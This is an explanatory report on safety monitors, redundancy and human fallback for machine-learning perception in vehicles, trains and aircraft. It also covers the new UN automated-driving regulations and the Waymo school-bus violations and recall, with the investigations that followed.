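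- **Unfamiliar inputs.** An out-of-distribution detector may compare a picture's brightness or contrast with the training pictures, or use an autoencoder, as SMIRK's input check does.
- **Uncertainty.** A network's own score is a poor guide because networks are often confidently wrong. One alternative, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network several times on the same picture with randomly chosen units switched off and measures how much the answers vary. The repeated runs cost time.
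- **Consistency.** A pedestrian should not vanish and reappear in successive pictures, or turn into a lamp post. But if the detector misses her in all fourteen pictures of an encounter, there is no inconsistency to find.

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues surveyed research on such monitors in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024). They argue that engineers should judge a monitor by how many wrong answers it catches, not how many strange inputs, because a network may handle an unusual picture well and fail on an ordinary one. They do not pick a best technique, because researchers evaluate the techniques differently and get conflicting results. In an earlier comparison by Ferreira and others, several methods did poorly despite good results in their original papers.

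### Monitors put to the test

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the range of a normal approach. An out-of-distribution detector measured four properties of each picture, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejected pictures with extreme values. The third monitor compared values inside the network with those recorded during correct detections in training.

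The test used 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 runways that were not in the training data. Under a strict criterion for the runway's position, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the pictures. The middle columns below give percentages of all pictures, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors accepted | Correct answers rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
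|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | – |
| ODD check | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution detector | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they discarded 41% of all pictures. Discarding the same number at random would have reduced the accepted errors to 12.0%, not much worse than the monitors' 10.5%. Only the monitor of internal values was clearly better than chance at picking out errors.

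The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ODD check, which is supposed to reject pictures from outside the approach even when the network is right about them. Dario and colleagues also chose simple methods to illustrate the principle, but they still judge that the monitors leave the system available too rarely for safety-critical use.

The ranking changed on degraded pictures. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of pictures. The out-of-distribution detector rejected every picture, while the monitor of internal values caught the error on only 4.7% of all pictures, because the noise had disrupted the values it relied on. Under medium frosted-glass blur, however, the network was wrong on 38.6% of pictures, and the out-of-distribution detector caught the error on only 6.0% of all pictures.

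A monitor can do better if its developers train it on the detector's actual mistakes. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor built to predict when a detector has missed a person in a photograph. It compares the detector's internal values with a description of the same photograph from DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and rejects the photograph if the two do not fit together.

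Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in a standard set of test photographs. Three established out-of-distribution methods raised this only to between 65.1% and 65.5% of the people in the photographs they accepted. The new monitor raised it to 84.5%, at a setting meant to reject 5% of the photographs in which the detector had missed nobody. In rain, snow and fog the gain was much smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%. Because this monitor is itself a neural network, its developers face the same problem of proving that it works. Running DINO also adds considerable computing time.

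### The simplex architecture

The simplex architecture, which computer scientist Lui Sha introduced for control systems, pairs a capable but unverified channel with a simple, verifiable one, so it doesn't rely on a second unproven network. The capable channel is normally in control. At each step, a monitor checks that channel's planned action against the safety limits, and the simple channel takes over if the action would break them.

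The difficulty for perception is to find a simple channel that can recognise danger at all. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, use a geometric program that groups lidar points into obstacles without identifying them. Earlier work had established when it is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x:

y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the program. If, for example, k is 0.02 and b is 0.2 metres, the program is certain to detect a one-metre obstacle at 40 metres, but a 60-centimetre one only at 20 metres. With the braking and delay assumed in the first section, the car can stop within 40 metres from about 74 km/h but within 20 metres only from about 49 km/h, so the guarantee covers small obstacles only if the car drives slowly.

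An earlier version, Perception Simplex, made the car brake for anything that the lidar program considered too close, including obstacles in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex adds two links between the channels:

1. The network passes its lane boundaries to the safety channel. The car still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane but only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane.
2. The safety channel passes obstacles to the network's planner, which gets one chance to find a safe path. If the new plan also fails the check, the safety channel brakes.

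Bansal and colleagues tested the first link in the driving simulator CARLA. They recorded the network's driving on an empty road, then replayed it with a parked obstacle present to mimic the network missing it. Each system made ten runs with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten with it in the next lane. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the network alone crashed every time, while both simplex versions always stopped. With it in the next lane, no system crashed, but Perception Simplex finished the route only once, while the new version finished seven times. They tested the second link in another simulator, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs by steering around the obstacle.

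The safety guarantee assumes that sensors work, lane detection is correct and obstacles stand still or move away. It therefore does not cover a woman walking into the car's path. The independence of lane and obstacle detection is also open to question, because in the CARLA test both come from one end-to-end network. If both fail together, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of a dangerous outcome:

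- Perception Simplex: f₁
- Synergistic Simplex: f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁)
- Network alone: f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁)

Here f₁ is the probability that the lane error alone causes the failure, f₂ is the probability that an uncorrected obstacle error causes it, and f₃ is the probability that the lane error also misleads the safety channel. With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the results are 20%, 56% and 92%. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but it could be large if the two errors often occur together.

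### Checking a detection against written rules

Another way to keep the safeguard simple is certified control, in which the network locates an object and a conventional program checks the detection. The network passes the program a "certificate" containing the picture, the object's position and the class the network assigned to it.

Roßbach and Leuschel (2023) built such a certificate checker for three German shunting signals in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*. Each signal shows two half-discs, and only their angle differs between signals. The checker cuts out the marked area, finds the outlines in it and looks for two separate shapes of similar size, both tilted within 18 degrees of the correct angle. Engineers can specify this check because railway designers drew the signals to a pattern, but they have no such pattern for pedestrians.

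The researchers made 28,283 pictures by pasting signals onto railway footage. On these pictures, the smallest of three detectors produced 4,597 false detections, and the checker rejected all but two of them. It also rejected about 3,800 correct detections, which reduced the share of signals found from 58% to 50%. This kind of checker cannot recover a signal the detector missed, because without a detection there is no certificate to examine.

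Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, therefore added a "safety shield" that stops the train if the detector finds nothing where a map shows a signal. They ran 500 simulations of a shunting journey for each combination of safeguards.

| Safeguards | Runs without a dangerous situation | Estimated distance, in model units |
|---|---|---|
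| None | 100% | 6.4 |
| Certificate checker | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Safety shield | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Both | 63.0% | 216.8 |

The train in the first row scored perfectly because it stopped almost immediately for a stop signal that did not exist, so a monitor's safety figures mean little unless they are reported with the distance travelled.

Adding the checker to the shield made the train less safe. Gruteser and colleagues traced the problem to signals that first permitted movement and then changed to stop. The shield had already registered the signal once, so it no longer intervened, and if the checker then wrongly rejected the detection of "stop", the train ran past the signal. When the team exempted stop signals from the checker, 80.4% of runs were safe, still slightly fewer than with the shield alone. We can infer little about real trains from these percentages, because the detector was weak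 and the pictures came from a small collection of videos. But the study shows that engineers have to test safeguards together, because one can undermine another.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

Many developers combine cameras, lidar and radar in the hope that one sensor will detect what another misses. If two channels each miss one object in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same object one time in a million. Much of the appeal is that testers could show each channel's rate with about 3,000 encounters without a miss, instead of the three million they would need to test the pair directly.

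Now suppose a tenth of each channel's misses have a shared cause that always defeats both. With p for the miss rate and β for the shared fraction:

P(both miss) = βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081 ≈ 1 in 10,000

The two channels together miss objects a hundred times more often than they would if their failures were independent, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared causes. Adding a third sensor with the same weakness would leave the combined miss rate at 1 in 10,000. Testing the two channels separately cannot reveal the problem, because each still misses one object in 1,000. Testers have to record whether the misses coincide, which again takes a very large number of encounters.

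In a common-cause failure, a single cause defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Some causes are physical, such as dense fog, which scatters both the light that reaches a camera and the pulses of a lidar. Radar penetrates fog better but gives a coarser picture, in which a person beside a parked car can be hard to distinguish from the car. A van can hide a child from all three sensors. The sensors may also share a power supply or a clock, or the same patch of mud on the bumper may cover them.

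Shared failures that come from training data are less obvious. If annotators overlook people in dark clothing in the camera pictures, and a program copies their labels to the lidar data, both the camera and lidar networks train on labels that omit those people. If the recording cars never encountered wheelchair users, neither network will have learned about them. Bansal and colleagues note that duplicating a component helps less against correlated and design-level faults, and they favour using different algorithms or kinds of sensor. The lidar program in their own system uses no training data, so it can't share the network's training-data gaps, although it still depends on the lidar.

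The error rates also depend on the rule for combining the channels. If the car brakes when either channel reports a person, it misses fewer people but brakes for every false alarm from either channel. If it brakes only when both agree, false alarms nearly disappear, but it misses anyone that either channel misses, about two people in 1,000 in this example.

### Needless stops and safe states

Even an apparently accurate monitor can cause many needless stops for each error it catches, because the errors are rare. Suppose a detector misses one person in 10,000 encounters, and a monitor catches 90% of these misses but raises a false alarm in 1% of the other encounters. In 10,000 encounters, the monitor catches 0.9 misses on average and causes about 100 needless stops. At ten encounters an hour, the car stops needlessly about every ten hours.

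In this example, the monitor does more harm than good if the average needless stop causes more than about 1% of the harm of failing to detect a person. Engineers can reduce false alarms by having the monitor stop the car only after three suspicious pictures in a row, but at ten pictures a second and 50 km/h, the car travels about three metres between the first and the third.

Whether stopping is safe depends on where the vehicle stops. A delivery robot moving at 6 km/h can halt within about two metres, and on most pavements it then only gets in people's way, but on a level crossing it could be hit by a train. A car can stop at the kerb of a quiet street, but stopping in a motorway lane exposes it to the traffic behind. Ferreira and colleagues make the same point about emergency braking, and observe that most studies of monitors end at the warning and don't examine what the vehicle should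 do next.

An aircraft in flight can't stop. If the monitors on a camera-based landing system reject its images, the crew must climb away and try again, which requires fuel, another way to navigate and a pilot or automatic system able to fly the manoeuvre. Small drones can make an emergency landing, but they must first find clear ground.

### People as the fallback

When no simple machine can take over, designers usually turn to a person. That person needs time to react, but a silent error gives no warning. In the first section's example, a driver supervising the car has to act while the woman is still far enough away. If the driver takes one second to react and then brakes as hard as the car would, the stopping distance is about 28 metres, against 21 for the automated system. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake by itself would hit her at about 35 km/h.

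The UN regulation on automated lane keeping normally gives the driver of a level 3 car at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car begins a stopping manoeuvre. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control in non-urgent situations. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers without another task and about 6 seconds for those who were reading, but individual times ranged from 2 to almost 26 seconds. A limit based on the average would therefore be too short for some drivers. Takeover requests also help only with problems that the car detects. If the detector misses a pedestrian and no monitor flags the error, the driver receives no request.

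People pay less attention when little happens. In experiments published in 1948, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about one in six during the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) drew on such findings to argue that automation leaves people with monitoring, which they do badly, and takes away the practice they need to step in when they must. A better network makes the problem worse, because a driver who has seen no error in a year has little reason to expect one today. A cabin camera can show where the driver is looking, but not whether the driver has understood the scene.

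Pilots have more training and usually more time, but neither guarantees a good outcome. In 2009, ice crystals blocked airspeed probes of the same design on Air France flight 447, a common-cause failure in conventional sensors. The autopilot disconnected and the crew had to take over. The aircraft was still flyable, but they lost control of it. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

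Remote assistants have the least time to react. They see the street through a video link, often after working on another vehicle's problem, and must first work out where the vehicle is. None of them could have saved the woman in the 1.4 seconds available. They can help a vehicle that has already stopped and requested guidance, such as whether it may pass a parked lorry. Remote assistance therefore still relies on the vehicle to detect that it needs help and reach a safe state. The guidance can also be wrong, as it was when a remote assistant made an error in Austin.

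Human errors are also less independent of sensor failures than redundancy calculations require. Low sun dazzles the driver and the camera at the same time, and a remote assistant who looks through the vehicle's cameras cannot see a pedestrian those cameras did not capture.

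## What must the maker of an automated car demonstrate before it is used?

Monitors, extra sensors and human fallback all have gaps, so someone still has to judge whether the complete car is safe enough to use. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body in Geneva that writes common rules for cars, adopted two parallel texts for that purpose: UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. Both apply to systems at level 3 or above, which perform the whole driving task within a stated operational design domain. Neither covers ordinary driver assistance, as the law firm blog Inside Global Tech (2026) explains.

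The two texts depend more on documents and audits than on a driving test. According to the minutes, a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely mainly on the maker's safety management, safety case and reports from service, and less on strict test methods with pass marks. The minutes appear in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page from GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rule-making.

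### One set of rules under two agreements

The UN adopted two texts because countries belong to two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, an authority in one country examines and approves a vehicle type, and the other countries that apply the regulation accept the approval without further checks. The agreement has 62 parties, according to an AFP report in The Korea Herald. More than half of them took part in the June vote, which was unanimous.

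The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, under which 13 countries voted for the same rules. A global technical regulation is a template for national law, and no country has to accept another's approval. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, states that each party should begin a national process to adopt all or part of the text. A party that decides it cannot do so must give the forum its reason in writing.

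Under mutual recognition, one authority's approval opens many markets, so its judgement carries great weight. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the provisions on authorities' competence would also bind authorities that only receive an approval from abroad. The British representative answered that they would bind only the authority granting the approval. The drafting group has since listed a review of mutual recognition as a topic for later amendments, according to a status report at GlobalAutoRegs.

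Regulation No. 185 will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to do so. The secretary of the responsible working party also told AFP that he expected January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an estimate of roughly one month. No maker can obtain an approval under the regulation until it takes effect. The GTR has formally existed since the June vote, but it binds no maker until a country turns it into national law.

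The guidance for applying the rules will arrive later still. It will explain the requirements and give examples without adding obligations (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). In September 2026 the working party sent a revised draft to the forum for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Authorities may therefore receive their first applications about two months before the guidance is adopted. The drafters are already planning at least two rounds of amendments to the rules, with final proposals due by January 2029, according to a request on GlobalAutoRegs.

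### The competent and careful human driver

The central principle is that an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as "a competent and careful human driver", as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports. This standard has no numerical threshold, and the drafting group's proposed guidance leaves it to makers to explain how they apply it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they may use a reference driver, a description of good driving behaviour or both, and the guidance would not favour any one approach.

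UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule on automated lane keeping, gives an example of a reference driver. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge a risk, and the brakes begin to act 0.75 seconds later. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. The model describes reactions to other vehicles on motorways, so applying it to a pedestrian is only an illustration. From 50 km/h, this driver needs about 33 metres to stop, compared with 21 metres for the automated car in the earlier example.

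In that example a woman steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead. If the model driver starts judging the risk at that moment, the car stops about 7 metres short of her. If the driver starts only when she enters the car's path, about two seconds later, the car is by then about 10 metres away and hits her at full speed, before the brakes act. The benchmark's result therefore depends on when a careful driver ought to have noticed her, and a maker who chooses the later moment sets a much easier target.

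Accident statistics also leave room for choice. The RAND calculation of 275 million miles without a death used the average American death rate, which includes deaths in drunk-driving crashes. About 31% of American road deaths in 2013 happened in crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver. Excluding these deaths, without adjusting for the small share of miles that impaired drivers cover, lowers the benchmark rate and raises the required distance to about 400 million miles. The proposed guidance therefore calls for care in selecting and interpreting data on driver populations.

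If a maker compares only total deaths, a car could meet the benchmark by avoiding crashes caused by speeding and fatigue, even if it regularly fails to detect people under umbrellas at dusk. The maker would find this problem by comparing the car with a human driver in each kind of encounter.

### What the maker has to show

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley Austin, is the most detailed public account of the requirements. It describes the draft GTR that the working party approved in January. By June the drafters had added the regulation's number to the text of Regulation No. 185, removed brackets and renumbered paragraphs. They had also changed some requirements on fallback and data recording, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

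The maker must first run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the life of the automated driving system. Independent auditors from inside and outside the company check these procedures periodically. For a pedestrian detector, they might ask who can stop the release of a retrained network, or what the company did the last time a test driver reported that the car had failed to detect a cyclist. Such an audit can expose a careless organisation, but it cannot establish that a particular network recognises people reliably, because even a well-run company can train a poor network.

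In the safety case, the maker must describe the operational design domain, identify the hazards and argue that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. The draft's performance requirements are broad. For example, "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", and the system must detect and respond to objects and events relevant to the driving task. Sidley points out that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements and prescribes no particular technology. The maker must therefore justify its own limit for missed pedestrians and the amount of testing that supports it.

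The maker must combine evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. It must show that its simulator is credible and explain the simulator's limits. The authority judges whether the test environments are suitable and can demand demonstrations or additional tests. It also audits the maker's scenario analysis to check whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions.

After approval, the maker must monitor its cars, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to revise the hazard analysis. One reportable event is a car's failure to reach a "mitigated risk condition", roughly a safe stop. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal for the guidance, notes that the regulation does not require a report if the car reaches that condition but stops in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way. A stop on a level crossing might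 therefore not need to be reported under this item, although other reporting duties could still apply.

Each car must also have a data recorder for automated driving. It stores safety-related data in a standard format, and the maker must provide the information investigators need to interpret it. A log of detected objects omits the people the network missed, so investigating a missed detection would also require camera images or other sensor data from the same moments.

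### Requirements for learned components

Neither Sidley's account nor the published UN summaries mention a separate test for neural networks or specific requirements for training data. The general duties apply to a learned component, so the maker must manage its development, explain it in the safety case and monitor its performance in service. Makers can draw on ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 to build the safety argument, as these standards are much more detailed.

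A separate UN document on artificial intelligence in vehicle safety systems, summarised at GlobalAutoRegs, states that safety systems in regulated vehicles do not continue learning while customers drive them. Retraining produces a new version, which the maker must validate, verify and assess again before distributing it under the existing UN rules on software updates. It is less settled which checks are required for a change of a given size, and the drafting group has included thresholds for updates in its list of later work.

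Regulators have acknowledged that they don't yet know how to examine this evidence. In March 2025 Britain and Germany proposed a UN group on AI in vehicles. Their proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025), explains that approval authorities and the technical services that test for them "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how makers develop AI functions. The forum agreed to set up the group to review existing standards and write guidance on best practice. The group's one-year plan proved too ambitious, and in March 2026 the forum adopted new terms of reference. Sweden supported them but said that somebody would eventually have to clarify how authorities should assess the use of AI.

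### Europe, the United States, Britain and China

The UN texts join national rules that differ in what the maker has to prove, and to whom.

| Where | Decision on the design before sale | Main evidence | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | An authority approves the type | Documents, audit of safety management, tests | In force since 2022, with limits on numbers |
| United States | The maker certifies the car itself | Compliance with general vehicle standards | No federal safety rule for automated driving |
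| Britain | Approval of the vehicle, then authorisation as self-driving | A test of safe and lawful driving, based on safety principles | Act passed in 2024, main scheme planned for 2027 |
| China | The authorities admit the model to the market | Safety case and conformity tests | Mandatory standard applies to new types from July 2027 |

In the European Union, Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles in a few uses, such as shuttles in a fixed area, journeys between two hubs and automated valet parking. According to its recitals, performance tests alone are not enough for such complex systems, so the maker must also document that the system is free of unreasonable risk. Unlike the UN texts, the regulation includes an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation (Annex II), although makers may justify a different one.

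By the rule of three, confirming that figure with 95% confidence takes 30 million hours of driving without a death. The EU's small-series scheme has limited such vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type each year. Even driving day and night, 1,500 cars would need more than two years to collect those hours. The maker therefore cannot have this evidence before approval and has to rely on other kinds of evidence.

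In March 2026 the EU began to lift the limit, starting with valet parking, where a car without a driver parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds tests for this use. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, for example behind a curve or just after the start of a downward ramp, and the car must stop in front of it. The car must also avoid all collisions with people or obstacles that cross its path in the direction of travel, which is stricter than the general rules.

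However, the maker specifies the size of the smallest relevant object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. If a maker specifies an object as tall as a six-year-old, the listed tests do not show whether the car stops for a crawling toddler. The approval authority sets the pass criteria and may demand additional scenarios, so it can correct this omission if its staff notice it.

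**United States.** American makers self-certify their cars against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA relies on recalls afterwards. No federal rule requires a safety case for automated driving before sale. Federal law also makes the UN approach difficult to copy. Sidley explains that the standards must be specific and objective, while a safety case depends on an assessor's judgement. The firm thinks the United States will almost certainly not turn the UN text into binding regulations, despite having voted for it.

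The regulatory changes of 2025 and 2026 have mostly removed obstacles to new designs. Some standards require equipment for a human driver, such as a foot control for the brakes. In *Technical Translation Research* (2025), NHTSA requested comments on a project that examined how 81 standards apply to unconventional vehicles. Earlier in 2025 the agency had opened its exemption programme for research and demonstration to American-built vehicles, and announced plans to revise its standards on gear selection, windscreens and lamps. None of these changes specifies how reliably a maker's network must detect pedestrians. In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

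In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an authorisation step, separate from vehicle approval. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. Ministers must publish a statement of safety principles for judging this. The principles must be framed so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and so that roads are safer overall than they would be without these vehicles. The second condition also covers indirect effects, such as confusion among other drivers when automated cars stop unexpectedly.

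Authorisation makes a named company responsible for how the car drives. While the system is driving, the person in the driving seat is largely immune from prosecution for how the car behaves. The motoring federation FIA similarly argued in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, when the UN adopted its rules, that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. The British government consulted on the principles in 2025 and planned to bring the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services from spring 2026.

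**China.** The government published the mandatory standard GB 44721-2026 on 30 July 2026. It applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. It replaces a voluntary standard from 2024 and covers passenger and goods vehicles at levels 3 and 4, but not automatic parking, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. Assessment combines a review of the safety case with conformity tests, according to IGARR's *China* (2026).

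The Chinese ministry of industry says its standards build on the GTR with more detailed requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). For example, if the user of a level 3 car does not take over, the car must be capable of changing lanes to stop at the roadside. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The user can reactivate the system only after restarting the car. Such rules are much easier to test than a general duty to reduce risk. The draft did not prescribe sensors, and Ian (2026), in *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked*, corrected online claims that level 4 cars would need a lidar.

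### Judging an argument or setting a test

The main criticism of outcome-based rules is that an authority has to judge an argument it lacks the expertise to challenge. The British and German statement about the missing frame of reference strongly supports this criticism, because both governments run approval systems. The maker also knows far more than the authority, because it has the recordings, the failed versions of the network and the engineers who built it. The authority sees mainly what the maker submits or what it knows to ask for. Outsiders could find the flaws in SMIRK's safety case only because the researchers had published it in full, whereas commercial safety cases are usually confidential.

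Fixed tests avoid much of this difficulty. An authority can put a dummy on a track, specify its size and speed, and see whether the car stops. The result does not depend on how well the maker writes, and another laboratory can repeat the test.

An unsafe system can still pass such tests. As with SMIRK's simulated encounters, a short series of successful runs cannot rule out rare failures, and runs chosen from a published list are not a random sample of traffic. A network might also learn to recognise the standard dummy better than real people because its developers practised for the test. Makers can also prepare for a test deliberately. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the laboratory emissions test and reduced their pollution only then. These weaknesses are the best argument for safety cases, which can include rare encounters and evidence from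 service that no short test programme would cover.

The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose members include the state agencies that register cars, supported the draft GTR's focus on performance-based rather than prescriptive requirements (AAMVA, 2026). This flexibility is reasonable for a technology whose designs differ so much, but it doesn't resolve the objection about expertise.

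Fixed tests and safety cases work better together because they fail in different ways. A fixed test can quickly reject a car that runs into an ordinary pedestrian, and a safety case can address unusual conditions such as an umbrella at dusk. The tests are most informative when the authority chooses some of them after reading the safety case and does not announce them in advance. For example, a reviewer who sees few people in work clothes in the training data could put a dummy in a reflective jacket on the track. The UN rules let authorities demand such tests, but choosing them well takes staff who understand both the data and the network. Under the 1958 agreement, a maker needs to convince only one authority, and may well apply to one with few such staff.

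## What do incidents and crash data show about automated cars in service?

In the United States, where makers certify their own cars, much of the evidence about driverless cars comes from their use after release. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published the most extensive crash statistics. In one well-documented case, its cars kept breaking a traffic law after the company had repaired the software.

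When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm. The law then requires other vehicles to stop and wait, although some states make exceptions for wide or divided roads.

### Driving past school buses

On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car without a safety operator approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car first stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove down its left side. On the way, it passed close to children who were getting off. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October. It considered similar earlier incidents likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

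School districts had already recorded cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. Atlanta's schools reported six between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The Austin district in Texas documented 19 in the school year that began in August. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one of them, the car passed the bus while a student who had just walked in front of the car was still in the road. Austin could count the cases because it had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses.

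Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The driving software includes a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the path.

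If this account is right, the cars had recognised the bus and begun to yield, so the error was in prediction and planning rather than detection. Waymo does not say in the filing whether the changed prediction method is learned. The explanation covers only some of the incidents. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, but Atlanta's first cases date from May, three months before the release.

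Waymo installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles and required no further work. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this situation, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

### After the remedy

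On 20 November the Austin school district complained of five more violations since Waymo's letter of 5 November announcing the software updates. Some of the cars involved may still have had the old software, because the rollout took until 17 November, but that does not explain the later violations. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Austin had issued its 20th citation by 1 December. Four more violations followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January.

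In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district also asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school, but Waymo refused.

The best-documented incident happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a preliminary account of it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A school bus had stopped on an undivided road in clear daylight, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped correctly, then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No",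 and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop, and nobody was hit.

The evidence points to different parts of the system in different incidents. Waymo attributes the recalled fault to prediction and planning. On 12 January, the car did not resolve by itself whether the signals were active, and a human assistant then gave it the wrong answer. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, and its preliminary account does not establish what the assistant could see or why the car requested help.

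Even less is known about the other incidents after the remedy. A video from 19 December shows a car slowing without fully stopping while an adult and a child cross in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*. The car may have failed to recognise the signals, or it may have recognised them and made a bad decision. Waymo said its work with the district had included collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests the company was examining how well its cars recognise the signals, but it does not establish a cause.

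On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the remedy was adequate. It did so because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date, according to the filing quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

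Neither statement shows whether the remedy worked. NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the filing. The period after the remedy was also much longer than the period between the faulty release and the remedy. If, for example, there were 15 violations in the three months before the remedy and 20 in the twelve months after it, while the fleet drove twice as much each month, most violations would have come after the remedy, but the rate per mile would have fallen to a sixth of its earlier level.

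Waymo's figure depends on how many violations lead to citations. In Austin, a citation requires a camera to record the car and the police to confirm the offence. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, though most buses stand idle during the summer holidays. If the cars met 3,000 a week, and there were 20 school weeks between March and November, they had 60,000 encounters. By the rule of three, a period without violations would put the violation rate below about 1 in 20,000 encounters. This would be strong evidence only if every violation in every city had led to a citation.

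### Showing that a fault has gone

Waymo wrote in its recall filing that it deployed the correction after "successful validation", but did not describe the tests.

1. The old software reproduces the fault in a test. Otherwise, success with the new software proves little.
2. The new software behaves correctly in the recorded encounters and in variations of them, with other buses, roads and light. These tests need a simulator or a track.
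3. The change has not damaged anything else. A car that has become more reluctant to clear the way for a bus might also block an ambulance.
4. The violations stop on the road.

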